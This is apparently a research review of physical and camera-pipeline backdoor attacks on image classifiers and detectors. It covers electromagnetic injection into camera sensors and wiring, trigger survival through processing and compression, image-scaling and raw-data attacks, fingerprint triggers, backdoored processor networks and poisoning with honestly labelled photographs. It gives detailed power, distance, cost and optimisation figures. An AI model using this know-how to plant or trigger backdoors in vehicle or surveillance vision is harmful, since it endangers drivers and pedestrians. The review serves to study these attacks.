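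A single missing row changes the colours of everything below it. The Bayer pattern alternates rows of red and green filters with rows of green and blue ones, so after a missing row the processor treats green measurements as red or blue, and red and blue measurements as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the rest of the picture turns purple. If another row goes missing further down, the colours below it return to normal, leaving a purple band between the two gaps. Losing an odd number of consecutive rows has the same effect as losing one, while losing an even number leaves the colours intact.

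Jiang and colleagues controlled the position, width and number of the bands by choosing when to send the pulses. Like Ren and colleagues, they took the timing from the radio signals that the camera gives off. They did not control the colour, which depends on the scene. On a standard colour chart, green areas turned purple and red ones turned green, but the grey squares stayed the same because their red, green and blue values are equal. A band across a grey road might therefore hardly show. Lost rows also leave the frame short, so the processor fills the bottom with rows from the previous picture.

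The attack worked on eight camera systems, including two dashboard cameras and a Google Pixel phone. Its maximum distance ranged from 1.5 cm to about 8 cm across devices, and a directional antenna extended it to just over 30 cm on the Raspberry Pi. The amplifiers were rated at 50 or 100 watts. But the researchers also built a transmitter no bigger than a large phone for less than $40 and stuck it to the back of a dashboard camera in a vehicle.

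With one band in the picture, object detectors missed, mislabeled or falsely detected at least one object in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the detector. Any one of these errors in a street scene counted as a success, so high rates are much easier to reach than for a backdoor attack, which succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer.

More recent work has produced other patterns in CMOS pictures, but no chosen shapes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, held an antenna about 5 cm from the cable of a CMOS camera and used a 3-watt amplifier. Translucent red, green and blue bands appeared in the picture. No rows were missing, which suggests that the signal changed the pixel values before the sensor converted them to numbers. The researchers could make the bands denser or sparser by adjusting the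 signal, but do not yet know how the bands form. The attack reduced the share of objects that one detector found from 72% to 51%, while another detector found almost as many as before.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interference produced noisy dots and coloured strips. With the antenna 5 cm from the sensor, the strips were barely noticeable below 2 watts. At 3 watts, they were no longer visible when the antenna was 20 cm away.

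| Experiment | Sensor | Distance | Power | Timing | Result in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler and colleagues | CCD | 3 cm; no effect beyond 50 cm | 0.1 watts | Known pixel rate, unknown start of frame | Readable picture in a random place, in the dark |
| Ren and colleagues | CCD | Mostly 7 cm; up to 1 m | 100-watt amplifier | Start of each frame and row, from the camera's own radio signals | Grey or coloured picture in a chosen place |
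| Jiang and colleagues | CMOS | 1.5 to 8 cm; just over 30 cm with a directional antenna | 50- or 100-watt amplifier | Start of each frame, from the camera's own radio signals | Purple bands of chosen height, width and number |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | CMOS | 5 cm from the cable | 3-watt amplifier | No synchronisation reported | Translucent rainbow bands |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | CMOS | 5 to 15 cm; nothing visible at 20 cm | 1 to 5 watts | No synchronisation reported | Noisy dots and coloured strips |

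Purple bands are limited in much the same way as the stripes from a flickering lamp, because they run across the whole picture. But they don't depend on the exposure time, and an attacker can put them at a chosen height without touching the camera's wires. A model could probably learn such a band as a trigger, though none of these experiments tested that.

### A mark injected through the wiring

Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoor in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*. They connected a device to the data wires between a CMOS camera module and a Raspberry Pi. They aimed to put a small mark in the top left corner of every picture, wherever the camera was pointing.

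The link sends each bit as a voltage difference of plus or minus 0.2 volts. In the ideal case, the device adds a signal twice as strong. If the sensor sends plus 0.2 volts and the device adds minus 0.4, the receiver gets minus 0.2 and records a 0 instead of a 1. If the two signals have the same sign, the receiver gets plus or minus 0.6 volts and still records the correct bit. The device contains two transmitters for each wire pair. When the attack is off, they send opposite signals that cancel out, and the camera works normally.

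The injected signal was weaker than intended and not synchronized with the image data, so some of the original bits survived. It also alternated rapidly between ones and zeros instead of encoding a particular pattern. The result was a patch of noise. The attacker could choose its position and size, but not the value of each pixel inside it.

A backdoor that responds to this patch needs training images that contain it. Collecting thousands of them with the real device would have been a lot of work, so the researchers simulated the patch, adjusting the strength and timing of the simulated signal until the pattern resembled a real one. They poisoned 2,000 of the 39,209 training images (5.1%) in a well-known collection of German traffic signs. These images all showed other signs, and the researchers relabeled them as the 120 km/h speed limit.

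They enlarged each image to 1,200 by 1,200 pixels and reversed the usual processing steps to estimate the raw sensor values. They then corrupted a patch of 80 by 80 pixels in the top left corner, processed the image again, and shrank it to 120 by 120 pixels for the model. This reduced the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. Each final pixel combines about 100 pixels from the enlarged image, which evens out small differences between simulated and real noise. The researchers also randomly varied the timing of the simulated signal between images, so the model saw many versions of the patch.

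In simulation, the backdoored model classified 94% of clean test images correctly, compared with 96% for a model trained without the poisoned images. It classified 94% of marked images as the 120 km/h sign. The model without the backdoor still classified 87% of the marked images correctly, so the high success rate came from the backdoor, not from the mark making the signs unreadable.

The hardware test used ten pictures of each of the 43 kinds of sign. When the camera captured all 430 with the attack device off, the model classified 83% correctly. The researchers attribute the drop from the simulation to changes in the position and brightness of the signs. They then switched the device on for the 420 pictures that didn't already show the 120 km/h sign, and the attack success rate was 91%. The model responded to the injected mark more reliably than it recognised ordinary signs, perhaps because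 the mark didn't pass through the lens and always landed in the same place.

The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. The abstract gives a clean accuracy of 91% and an attack success rate of 83%, the results section reverses the two, and the conclusion gives an attack success rate of 92%. The figures in the results section come with a full breakdown of the model's answers, so they are the ones to use. The choice makes little difference to the comparison that follows.

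### Why the printed mark did so much worse

For comparison, the researchers added the same kind of mark to the test pictures in software, printed them, and photographed the prints, which gave an attack success rate of 11%. *Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues) reported a similar gap in an earlier experiment with handwritten digits. The success rate there was 91% for the injected mark and 18% for conventional tampering with the input image.

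Oyama and colleagues attribute the 11% to the position of the printed mark, which shifted with the camera's view. In training, the mark had always appeared in one corner, at one size. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in other backdoors with fixed triggers. The printer's inks, the lens or the colour filters could also have changed the mark's fine pattern.

The backdoor may not have caused all of the 11%. The model misread 17% of clean signs in the hardware test, and some of those errors could have been 120 km/h answers, since several of the other signs are also speed limits. Oyama and colleagues report an untampered model's results only for the simulation, so the hardware test has no baseline for comparison.

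The comparison is a fair test of one trigger, but it doesn't show that attacks through the wiring work better than physical triggers in general. Oyama and colleagues made the backdoor for the electronic mark and then tried it with a printed one. Xu and colleagues' laser spots also did poorly until the researchers varied the spots' position and appearance in the training images. An attacker who planned to use a printed mark would train the model with marks of different sizes in different places. Oyama and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know how large a gap would remain.

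Interfering with the wiring does have a clear advantage when a trigger must stay at fixed coordinates. A sticker on a sign moves through the picture as the car approaches, but the injected mark stays in place. The mark is also absent from the physical scene, so pedestrians and other drivers can't see it.

### From activation to planting

The attacker in this experiment had physical contact with the wires between the sensor and the processor, and the researchers set the timing with an oscilloscope connected to those wires. Jiang and colleagues object that the design of real cameras prevents outside access to these wires, and present their own attack as a way around this. Oyama and colleagues suggest that someone could rent a shared car, connect the device and leave. A GPS signal could then switch it on near a chosen sign. Ideguchi (2025), a presentation on car image sensor security from the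 Japanese research institute AIST, lists the attack as a threat if the attacker can install a device in the vehicle and the image data carries no code that would expose tampering.

Oyama and colleagues also assume that the victim already uses the backdoored model. They mention a dishonest employee of an annotation company, who has file access and can change labels, as one way this could happen. They made the 2,000 poisoned images with software and used the wired device only to produce test images. The 91% is therefore a result about activating an existing backdoor, and the experiment did not try to plant one through the camera.

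The device could in principle also produce training images, if the car's pictures went into a training set. But annotators would label the pictures correctly, as with the yellow notes, so the attacker would have to switch the device on only in front of 120 km/h signs. GPS might make that possible, but the car would have to pass a lot of signs, and nobody has tested whether the pictures would be enough to plant a backdoor.

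*CamPI* describes an attack through another part of the hardware, the camera's power supply. The attack produces stripes and, with a more elaborate signal, finer patterns. It is meant to fool models that have no backdoor.

The most direct way to set exact pixel values on a CMOS camera is to replace the data on the link instead of adding noise to it. The attacker could then send the white 3-by-3-pixel square or a faint pattern over the whole frame, but only as raw sensor values, which the image signal processor still has to turn into a picture.

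## Does the camera's own processing erase a trigger, or can it supply one?

Camera processing can either erase a trigger or supply one. The image signal processor (ISP), file compression and resizing can all damage a trigger's fine detail. But an attacker who knows the rules these steps follow can calculate which raw values will produce a chosen picture, and an attacker who controls the ISP can program it to add the trigger.

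### What resizing leaves of a small mark

Suppose a 3-by-3-pixel white mark appears in a 1,200-by-1,200-pixel frame, and the training software shrinks the frame to 120 by 120 pixels. Each side shrinks tenfold, so the mark becomes 0.3 pixels wide.

If the software shrinks the picture by plain averaging, each final pixel is the mean of a block of 100 original ones. A mark that falls inside one block covers nine of those pixels, so against a black background it leaves a single dark grey pixel with a brightness of about 23 out of 255. If the mark crosses the edge of a block, that brightness spreads over two or four final pixels.

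Some software uses nearest-neighbour scaling instead, which keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 99. The mark is three pixels wide and three pixels high, so the chance that it covers a pixel the software keeps is 3/10 × 3/10, or 9%. If it does, the small picture contains one fully white pixel. Otherwise the mark disappears.

Neither result is much use as a trigger unless the attacker can control exactly where the mark lands. To leave a 3-by-3-pixel square in the shrunken image, the attacker needs a 30-by-30-pixel mark in the original. Oyama and colleagues' injected mark survived partly because it was 80 pixels wide before shrinking.

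### What demosaicing and denoising do to fine patterns

The clean-label attack *Checkerboard* uses about the finest-grained trigger possible. It slightly brightens and darkens alternate pixels in a chessboard pattern. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 96% of the time with this pattern added to only 20 training images.

The chessboard pattern was added to finished images. If an attacker added the same pattern to raw values from a sensor with a Bayer filter, demosaicing would destroy it. The green filters occupy the white squares of the chessboard, and the red and blue filters share the black ones. The pattern would therefore raise every green value and lower every red and blue one, or the reverse. The finished picture would have an even green or magenta tint instead of squares, and automatic white balance might remove the tint as well.

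Larger squares survive demosaicing. In the 1,200-pixel frame, an attacker could use squares ten pixels wide, which shrink to one pixel each. But those squares have to line up with the blocks that the software averages. If the pattern is off by a fraction *a* of a square horizontally and *b* vertically, each block contains some bright pixels and some dark ones, which partly cancel out:

`remaining contrast = (1 - 2a) * (1 - 2b)`

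A pattern misaligned by two original pixels both horizontally and vertically keeps 36% of its contrast (0.6 × 0.6). If it is misaligned by five pixels in either direction, it keeps none. An attacker who controls the raw data could keep the pattern aligned, but a pattern printed on a road sign would not stay aligned as the car approaches.

Denoising makes each pixel more like its neighbours. The simplest method replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 area around it. On a chessboard pattern, that area contains five pixels of one kind and four of the other, so one ninth of the contrast remains. In a 5-by-5 area the split is 13 to 12, which leaves one twenty-fifth. *Checkerboard* changes each pixel by about 10 brightness levels out of 255, so 3-by-3 averaging reduces the change to about 1.1 levels and 5-by-5 averaging to about 0.4.

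On CIFAR-10, the smaller filter cut the attack success rate from 96% to 65%, and the larger one cut it to about 1%. A change of roughly one brightness level was therefore still enough for the attack to work most of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to real cameras, whose denoisers are usually designed to smooth flat areas without blurring edges.

### What compression does

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of standard patterns, from a flat tone to fine checks, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding is generally coarsest for the finest patterns, which people notice least, so a faint trigger made of fine detail can easily disappear or change. Lower quality settings make the rounding coarser.

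The *Checkerboard* researchers tested JPEG compression at four quality settings, with squares one pixel wide and two pixels wide. They also tried doubling the strength of the trigger at test time. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| JPEG quality | One-pixel squares | One-pixel squares, double strength | Two-pixel squares | Two-pixel squares, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 53% |
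| 75 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 24% | 95% |
| 85 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 48% | 98% |
| 95 | 45% | 89% | 53% | 98% |

The researchers put the larger squares into 100 training images and the smaller ones into only 20, which gave the larger squares an advantage. With 20 images each and no compression, the larger squares worked 34% of the time and the smaller ones 96%. A trigger that can withstand compression is therefore harder to plant. On larger photographs, 224 pixels wide, the two-pixel version required 650 poisoned images, half of the target class. At JPEG quality 75, it succeeded only 32% of the time, or 83% when the trigger was made one and a half times as strong.

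These results probably overstate the problem for an attacker at the capture stage. The researchers compressed images in which the squares were already one or two pixels wide, but a camera compresses a photograph at full size, before anyone shrinks it. A square in a 4,000-pixel photograph would have to be about 18 pixels wide to become one pixel wide in a 224-pixel image. That is more than twice the width of a JPEG block, so JPEG should preserve it much better. Keeping the squares aligned would probably be harder than getting them through compression.

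In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a wider range of faint triggers. They compressed all the training images, poisoned and clean, as a dataset owner would before storing or sending them. Most tests used a neural-network compressor and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

On CIFAR-10, an attack that hides its trigger in an image's fine detail succeeded 12.5% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. An attack that reduces the number of colour levels succeeded 44% of the time, and one that slightly warps the image succeeded 78% of the time. The warp may survive better because it moves larger shapes as well as fine detail, but its success rate dropped to 17% on a different classifier. Rates were similar with JPEG 2000, a conventional format. Two clean-label attacks on traffic signs succeeded 10% and 17% of the time.

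Some earlier attacks use compression traces as the trigger. These also failed, with success rates of 23% and 27% on CIFAR-10. If every picture in the dataset has been through the same compressor, the traces no longer distinguish the poisoned ones.

### An encoder that creates the trigger

In Li, Chen and Chen's experiments, compression did less damage to the triggers when the attacker controlled the encoder, the software that compresses the picture. Many encoders can use more data for some parts of an image than for others. Li and colleagues used this feature to preserve the parts that held the trigger, and ordinary software could still open the files. The success rate of the frequency-based attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.5% to 95%, while the two clean-label attacks reached only 45% and 50%.

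The encoder protected the trigger, and its uneven compression also became part of the trigger. In one check on the frequency-based attack, the success rate was 84% with the original trigger and still 42% without it.

The researchers also designed an attack that uses only uneven compression. The encoder keeps more fine detail in alternate squares of a checkerboard pattern than in the others. People can hardly see the difference, but the model learns to respond to it. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with both the neural-network compressor and JPEG 2000. When the researchers recompressed the traffic-sign images as JPEGs at quality 75, the checkerboard attack still worked 89% of the time, while the protected frequency-based trigger fell to 18%.

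In this attack, compression, which normally damages triggers, creates one. The researchers assumed that the attacker compresses a dataset and publishes it, but an encoder inside a camera would be in a similar position because it produces the first file that anyone sees. However, they did not test a camera, and their images needed no further shrinking. Training software that reduced a large photograph to a tenth of its width would average away much of the fine detail that this trigger depends on. The researchers also gave the poisoned images false labels in this test, which a camera cannot do.

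### Training a model for the printed trigger

For an attacker using a larger physical trigger, denoising and compression are less of a problem than changes in how the trigger looks from one photograph to the next. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) prepared a model for these changes by varying the trigger in its training images.

The attack in this study targets software that estimates the distance to every point in a picture from a single camera. It is meant to make a car with a patch on its rear disappear from the depth map, so that a vehicle behind it detects no obstacle. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset with altered images and depth maps, so planting the backdoor requires file access.

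The researchers first matched colours. They printed a white patch, photographed it, changed the digital patch to the colour in the photograph, and printed it again. After five rounds, they used the resulting colour in the poisoned training images. This accounts for some of the colour changes that the printer, the lighting and the camera cause.

They then rotated and resized the patch, shifted its position and changed its colour slightly. They also added simulated fog, snow and frost to the training images. Researchers call such changes augmentations.

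To measure success, Guo, Zhou and colleagues counted how many pixels on the target car still had an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the correct one. A lower share means a more successful attack. For one depth model, the results were:

| Test condition | Patch without augmentation | BadDepth |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 17% |
| Patch in a different position | 58% | 18% |
| Simulated snow | 73% | 20% |

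The two methods worked equally well when the test images resembled the training images, but the one with augmentation worked better when they didn't. A separate comparison showed that each group of augmentations mainly helped with the kind of change it simulated. Varying the patch's position and angle did little to help with frost, and simulating weather didn't help when the patch was in a new position.

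Guo and colleagues attached the printed patch to a real car. The car disappeared from the depth maps, whereas a patch trained without augmentation had almost no effect. They didn't have the true distances, so they reported only how much the estimates changed. They also simulated the bad weather. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the patch works through a real camera, but it gives no success rate to compare with other attacks.

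None of the augmentations simulates demosaicing or denoising. That probably matters little for a plain patch 40 pixels wide, and the backdoor survived compression to 60% of the original quality. Augmentation would help less with a trigger made of single pixels, and it cannot help if the camera removes the pattern completely.

### Raw values tuned to one processor

An attacker with access to the raw data can take the ISP into account more directly. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked an image classifier that had no backdoor. They calculated small changes to raw data that fooled it after one ISP processed the data, but not after another did.

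Attackers usually calculate such a change by working backwards from the classifier's output to find how each input value affects it. This requires knowing the mathematics of every step in between, but manufacturers keep the workings of their ISPs secret. Phan, Mannan and Heide therefore trained a neural network to imitate each ISP, using pairs of raw and finished images. A general imitation was often not accurate enough, so they trained it further on slightly altered versions of the images they wanted to attack. They then worked backwards through the imitation and used the result on the real hardware.

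For a picture x and a change d to its raw values, they minimised:

`error(A(x + d), target) + error(B(x + d), B(x))`

Here A and B are the classifier's answers after ISP A or ISP B has processed the picture. The first term pushes A towards the attacker's chosen label, and the second keeps B as it was. The formula has one more term for each additional ISP to be left unaffected.

The researchers tested two hardware ISPs and two simple software ones. They displayed 1,000 pictures on a monitor, photographed them, and added the calculated changes to the raw data. The attack produced the chosen label in 92% to 98% of cases on the target ISP, and changed the classifier's answer in fewer than 5% of cases on the others. When the calculation left out the terms for the other ISPs, the changes often affected them too, in up to 94% of cases for the two most similar ISPs.

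The same altered raw data looked different after each ISP. One hardware ISP removed the change from dark areas of the picture, while others left it there. A fine pattern that survives in one camera may therefore disappear in another, even if both supply pictures to the same model.

The researchers also tested an attack that needed no access to the raw data. They showed altered pictures on the monitor, with the changes tuned to one of two lenses. The attack worked about 90% of the time on the intended lens and less than 10% on the other, but the changes had to be stronger to survive the lens. The camera also stood on a tripod in front of the monitor, so the test provides little evidence about objects outdoors.

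A backdoor attacker could use the same method to make a trigger that appears only in pictures from one type of camera. Testers with a different camera would then have trouble activating the backdoor. Phan and colleagues did not try this. They calculated a new pattern for every picture, so their changes would not work as a trigger without modification, because a backdoor needs a pattern that the model can recognise across many pictures. Their results do show that an attacker can predict the output of an ISP without knowing how it works.

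### Pictures that appear only after resizing

Resizing can also help the attacker. Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,200 to 120 pixels per side keeps only one pixel in 100. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker changes just those pixels, so the large picture looks almost the same but the small one can show something completely different. The attacker must know the final size and the scaling method.

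Other common methods, such as bilinear and bicubic scaling, combine a few original pixels to make each output pixel. When the image is shrunk a lot, some versions of these methods still ignore most of the original pixels, so the attack works on them too. The attack is much harder if the software averages every pixel, because the attacker would have to change the overall brightness and colour of each block of pixels, which people could see.

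Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, moved this attack to the raw data. They looked for raw values that the ISP would turn into an ordinary-looking large picture, and that scaling would then turn into a chosen small one:

`large = ISP(raw)`

`minimise: difference(large, cover) + c * difference(shrink(large), hidden)`

The attacker wants people to see the cover at full size and the model to receive the hidden picture. A higher value of c makes the hidden picture clearer but leaves more visible traces in the full-size image.

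Like Phan and colleagues, Li and Chen trained a neural network to imitate an ISP that they could not work backwards through directly. They made 100 altered raw files for an open-source ISP, using five hidden pictures. Once the files had been processed and shrunk, a classifier gave every image the same label as its hidden picture. This held for both nearest-neighbour and bicubic scaling. The nearest-neighbour versions were better disguised because the attacker had to change fewer pixels.

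The attack's success rate fell to zero when Li and Chen replaced each raw value with the average or median of its neighbours. The altered pixels stand out from those around them, so even light smoothing removes them. The attack did work on an ISP with its own smoothing filter, because they had included that filter in the calculation. A denoising step they hadn't expected would probably defeat it.

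The hidden picture could let an attacker carry out a dirty-label attack without anyone changing a label. Suppose the large picture shows a speed-limit sign, and the small one shows a stop sign with a yellow note on it. An annotator sees the large picture and correctly labels it "speed limit". The model then trains on the stop sign with the yellow note, labeled "speed limit", as the attacker wants.

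This is an inference from how the attack works. Li and Chen mention that attackers could use image scaling to poison training data, but they tested only how already trained models classified the images. An attacker would also need to replace the raw data in the camera many times. The attack would fail if the annotator saw the shrunken version or if the training software cropped the image before shrinking it.

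### One phone's pictures as the trigger

A camera can supply a trigger even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, the trigger is the camera fingerprint of one chosen phone. Lens dirt, defective pixels, sensor noise and the camera's methods for demosaicing, white balance and compression all contribute to this fingerprint. The backdoored model gives the attacker's answer for any picture from that phone and classifies pictures from other phones correctly.

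The researchers used ten phones of different models. Each phone took 200 pictures of each of ten kinds of object, which made 20,000 pictures, half for training and half for testing. Each phone also took 150 pictures of other objects, bringing the total to 21,500. The researchers used these extra pictures to check that the model responded to the phone and not to the objects photographed.

The simplest way to plant this backdoor would be to give the attacker's label to every training picture from the chosen phone, a poisoning rate of 10%. According to the researchers, this doesn't work well on standard networks such as ResNet18, because they mostly learn from shapes and objects and the phone's fingerprint is much fainter. A network can fit the false labels by memorising individual pictures without learning the fingerprint they share. It then does well on the training data but doesn't give the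 attacker's label to new pictures from the same phone. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's main results cover only the method the researchers developed instead, so they don't show how badly plain relabeling failed.

In the first of that method's three steps, the researchers trained a network to distinguish pictures taken with the chosen phone from pictures taken with the others. This network did not have to recognise objects, so it could specialise in fingerprints.

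They then built a larger network, called the teacher, around the part that extracts fingerprints. They added 32 filters that bring out edges in each colour, because demosaicing methods differ most visibly at edges. The teacher also compared how its internal measurements varied together, instead of only averaging them as a standard network would. They trained the teacher on the relabeled pictures, and it learned the backdoor.

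The teacher's unusual design could make a customer suspicious, so the last step transferred the backdoor to an ordinary network, the student. The student trained on the same pictures, but with an extra term in its training objective:

`loss = label error + λ * (student features - teacher features)^2`

The features are the network's internal description of a picture just before it outputs a label, and λ sets how much weight they get. The extra term trains the student to represent the fingerprint as the teacher does, which it would not learn from the labels alone.

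With ResNet18 as the student, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of new pictures of the ten familiar kinds of object and on 95% of pictures of other objects. Accuracy on pictures from the other nine phones was 92%, about the same as for a model without a backdoor. The attack success rate was above 90% on all four network designs the researchers tried.

The attacker needs full control over training to carry out these steps. Someone who only contributes photographs cannot choose the network's design, add a term to its training objective or train it to copy a teacher network. In this study, even control over the labels was not enough for some standard networks.

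The trigger may also not be specific to one phone. Phones of the same model normally share their demosaicing and compression software, so a second phone of the same model might activate the backdoor too. That would make the backdoor easier for the attacker to use, but also more likely to be discovered by accident. The experiment couldn't test this because all ten phones were different models.

The researchers used an object detector to find and crop the object in each photograph, rather than shrinking the whole photograph to the network's input size. A small crop needs less shrinking than a full photograph of about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, so more of the fingerprint is likely to survive. A dataset of whole photographs could be a harder test.

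### A processor that edits the scene

Some newer cameras use neural networks for parts of the ISP, such as removing noise, rain or haze. These networks learn from training data, so they can have backdoors of their own. In *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained networks that remove a person from the picture if the person wears a cloak with a particular repeating pattern.

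A denoising network normally trains on pairs of pictures, one noisy and one clean. To plant the backdoor, the researchers photographed a person in the cloak from various angles and distances, cut the person out, and pasted the cut-out into the noisy pictures but not the clean ones. The network learned to replace the cloak with whatever would plausibly be behind it. The repeating pattern helps because the network can identify the area to fill from any visible piece of the cloak, even a folded one.

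The researchers had to match the noise on the pasted person to the noise in the rest of the picture. Otherwise, the network could have learned to recognise the lack of noise instead of the cloak, and a real cloak in front of a camera would not have activated the backdoor.

At first the networks filled the area with a blur, because many different backgrounds could be behind the cloak and a network that minimises its average error tends to produce a mixture of them. The researchers added a second network, trained to distinguish real patches of background from invented ones, and trained the ISP network to produce patches that the second network would classify as real. This made the invented background sharper and more natural, though not necessarily correct.

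For the main test, Zhu and colleagues recorded a person in a real cloak walking through two video clips totaling 960 frames. An object detector found the person in 95% of the original frames, but in none after two backdoored networks had processed the clips. When the backdoored networks had not been trained against a second network, the detector still found the person in 0.5% or 1.7% of frames. The researchers also showed pictures to 89 volunteers, and the attack deceived 73% of them. On pictures without the cloak, the backdoored networks worked almost as well as clean ones.

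In one variant, a small patch on an object is enough to make the network remove the whole object. The researchers used this to erase stop signs. In a simpler preliminary attack, a denoising network replaced a trigger with a stop sign that was not in the scene. A compromised ISP can therefore add objects as well as remove them.

In the main version, the attacker is a dishonest vendor or contractor who trains the ISP network. Zhu and colleagues also describe a weaker attacker who can change at most 10% of the training data. This attacker cannot add the second network, so the attacker trains a separate model that produces sharp backgrounds and uses its output as the "clean" pictures. Both attackers act before the camera reaches its owner, and later only need to wear the cloak.

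Pictures from such a camera could end up in another model's training set. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, but nothing about the attack would prevent it. Annotators would label the altered pictures by what they saw, and there would be no originals for comparison because Zhu and colleagues assume that the camera does not save its raw data.

Removing people does not by itself plant a backdoor in the second model, which would never receive images of the cloak. To plant one, the ISP would have to add a trigger to pictures of the target class. The false stop sign suggests that a network could learn this kind of edit, such as adding a small mark to every speed-limit sign. All the labels would be correct, and the attacker wouldn't have to visit any signs or choose any files. This scenario combines results from separate experiments, none of which has shown that it works from start to finish.

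Someone who can change the camera's firmware, its built-in software, could add a mark without a backdoored network. A short piece of code could apply the patch formula to each finished picture before the camera compresses it. The mark would not pass through the lens, demosaicing or denoising, so it would have to survive only compression and resizing. But marking every picture would be of little use for planting a backdoor, because the mark would appear with every label. The attacker would need code that recognises the target class, or a camera that mostly photographs it.

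Tampered hardware can also create a backdoor without changing any images. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) modified the design of a commercial accelerator, a circuit that runs neural networks. While running a traffic-sign classifier, the accelerator replaced 30 of the model's parameters (0.069%) with values that made the model misread stop signs carrying a trigger. The stored model was unchanged, so checking its file would not reveal the backdoor.

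This attack uses no poisoned training data, but the attacker still has to get the trigger into the picture. The attacker also needs access to the chip's design or manufacture, and later to a device that contains the chip, which Warnecke and colleagues consider realistic for states and multinational corporations. A camera that uses a neural network as its ISP may run it on a similar accelerator, so the same method could perhaps compromise a clean ISP, but they tested it only on the traffic-sign classifier.

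## Can a backdoor be planted using only what the camera records?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the backdoor by editing image files, and many also changed the labels. Now suppose the attacker can only put objects in front of a camera or change the light, while other people collect the pictures, label them honestly and train the model.

A backdoor can be planted this way, but the evidence is limited. Unedited photographs with correct labels have planted backdoors in face recognition models, though only for some pairs of people. In 2020, researchers proposed two attacks for nearly this situation, one using lamps and the other billboards, but they tested neither from start to finish with a real camera.

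### How a correct label can teach a false rule

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, recount an example from earlier research. A training set contained a correctly labeled picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained model became more likely to answer "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background.

A label applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate which part matters. If only one person's training photos have a pink background, the background predicts that person's name as well as the face does. An attacker can exploit this by making a trigger appear with only one class, for example by putting yellow notes only on speed-limit signs.

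The difficulty is that the model usually has better clues. Take a simple classifier that adds up the evidence for each class into a score and turns the scores into probabilities. When it trains on a picture that contains the trigger, it strengthens the link between the trigger and the correct label in proportion to its remaining doubt:

`push on the trigger = 1 - probability of the correct label`

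If the model can already use the digits on a speed-limit sign to give the right answer a probability of 99%, the push is 0.01. If the sign is dirty and the probability is only 60%, the push is 0.4, or 40 times as strong. The model therefore learns little about the trigger from clear pictures.

A weak link makes no difference when the attacker later puts the note on a clear stop sign.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) stamped a small pattern onto pictures from one class at a time and left the labels alone. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They addressed this by altering the pictures to make the real object harder to recognise, which requires access to the files. Someone who can only change the scene might get part of the same effect by choosing signs that are dirty, distant or half hidden,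 but Turner and colleagues did not test that.

### What models have learned from unedited photographs

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, ran the most direct test with real photographs, as a baseline for a more elaborate attack. They photographed ten volunteers with two Samsung phones. For each test, they added photographs of one person in sunglasses to the training set, labeled with that person's correct name. They checked whether the trained model mistook a second person in the same sunglasses for the first.

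When the sunglasses photographs made up 10% of the first person's training pictures, the attack success rate on a ResNet50 network was 0% for four pairs of people and 82% for a fifth. In the fifth pair, the target already wore black glasses in most of the training pictures, and the model confused the two people 26% of the time even without sunglasses photographs in the training set. In a separate test, removing the 34 pictures of the target that most resembled the second person in sunglasses lowered the success rate from 62% to 6%. On another network, VGG16, the rate ranged from 0% to 99% across six pairs.

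An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor using only a camera and correct labels, but can't rely on this working. The experiments also used small datasets of cropped faces, and the researchers could ask the target to pose in the sunglasses.

Yang and colleagues found that far fewer real photographs can have some effect. They used a dataset that labels both the object in each picture and its setting, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed every picture with one setting from the training data, then put a few back, all from one class. For example, the only autumn pictures in training might show aeroplanes. They counted how often the model misclassified other objects in autumn scenes as aeroplanes.

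Ten such pictures, among tens of thousands, changed the count significantly in five of nine trials. This statistical shift in the model's errors is far short of a trigger that works on demand. The researchers had also removed all the other pictures with that setting, so the training data contained no counterexamples to the false rule. An attacker who uses yellow notes can't remove pictures of the yellow notes that other people have stuck on other things.

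In a separate test with patterns added by software, one to three examples could be enough to affect a model's predictions. Random noise spread over the whole picture generally had a stronger effect than a small mark, so an attacker might do better with stripes of light than with a sticker. However, the measure counted every test picture for which the probability of the target class rose by more than ten percentage points, whether or not the model's answer changed. The noise was also identical each time, whereas light in a real scene would vary.

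### Registering a face under flickering lamps

In the LED attack from *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, LED lamps cast coloured stripes on the victim's face during registration, and the attacker later tries to pass as the victim under similar lamps. The system stores the striped pictures under the victim's real name, so the label is correct, and the attacker never accesses any files.

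What happens next depends on how the system handles new faces. Some systems retrain their model when someone registers, and the model can then learn to link the stripes with the victim's name. That would be a true backdoor. Other systems keep the model fixed. They store a list of numbers that describes the registered face, called a template, and compare later pictures with it:

`accept if distance(new face, stored template) < threshold`

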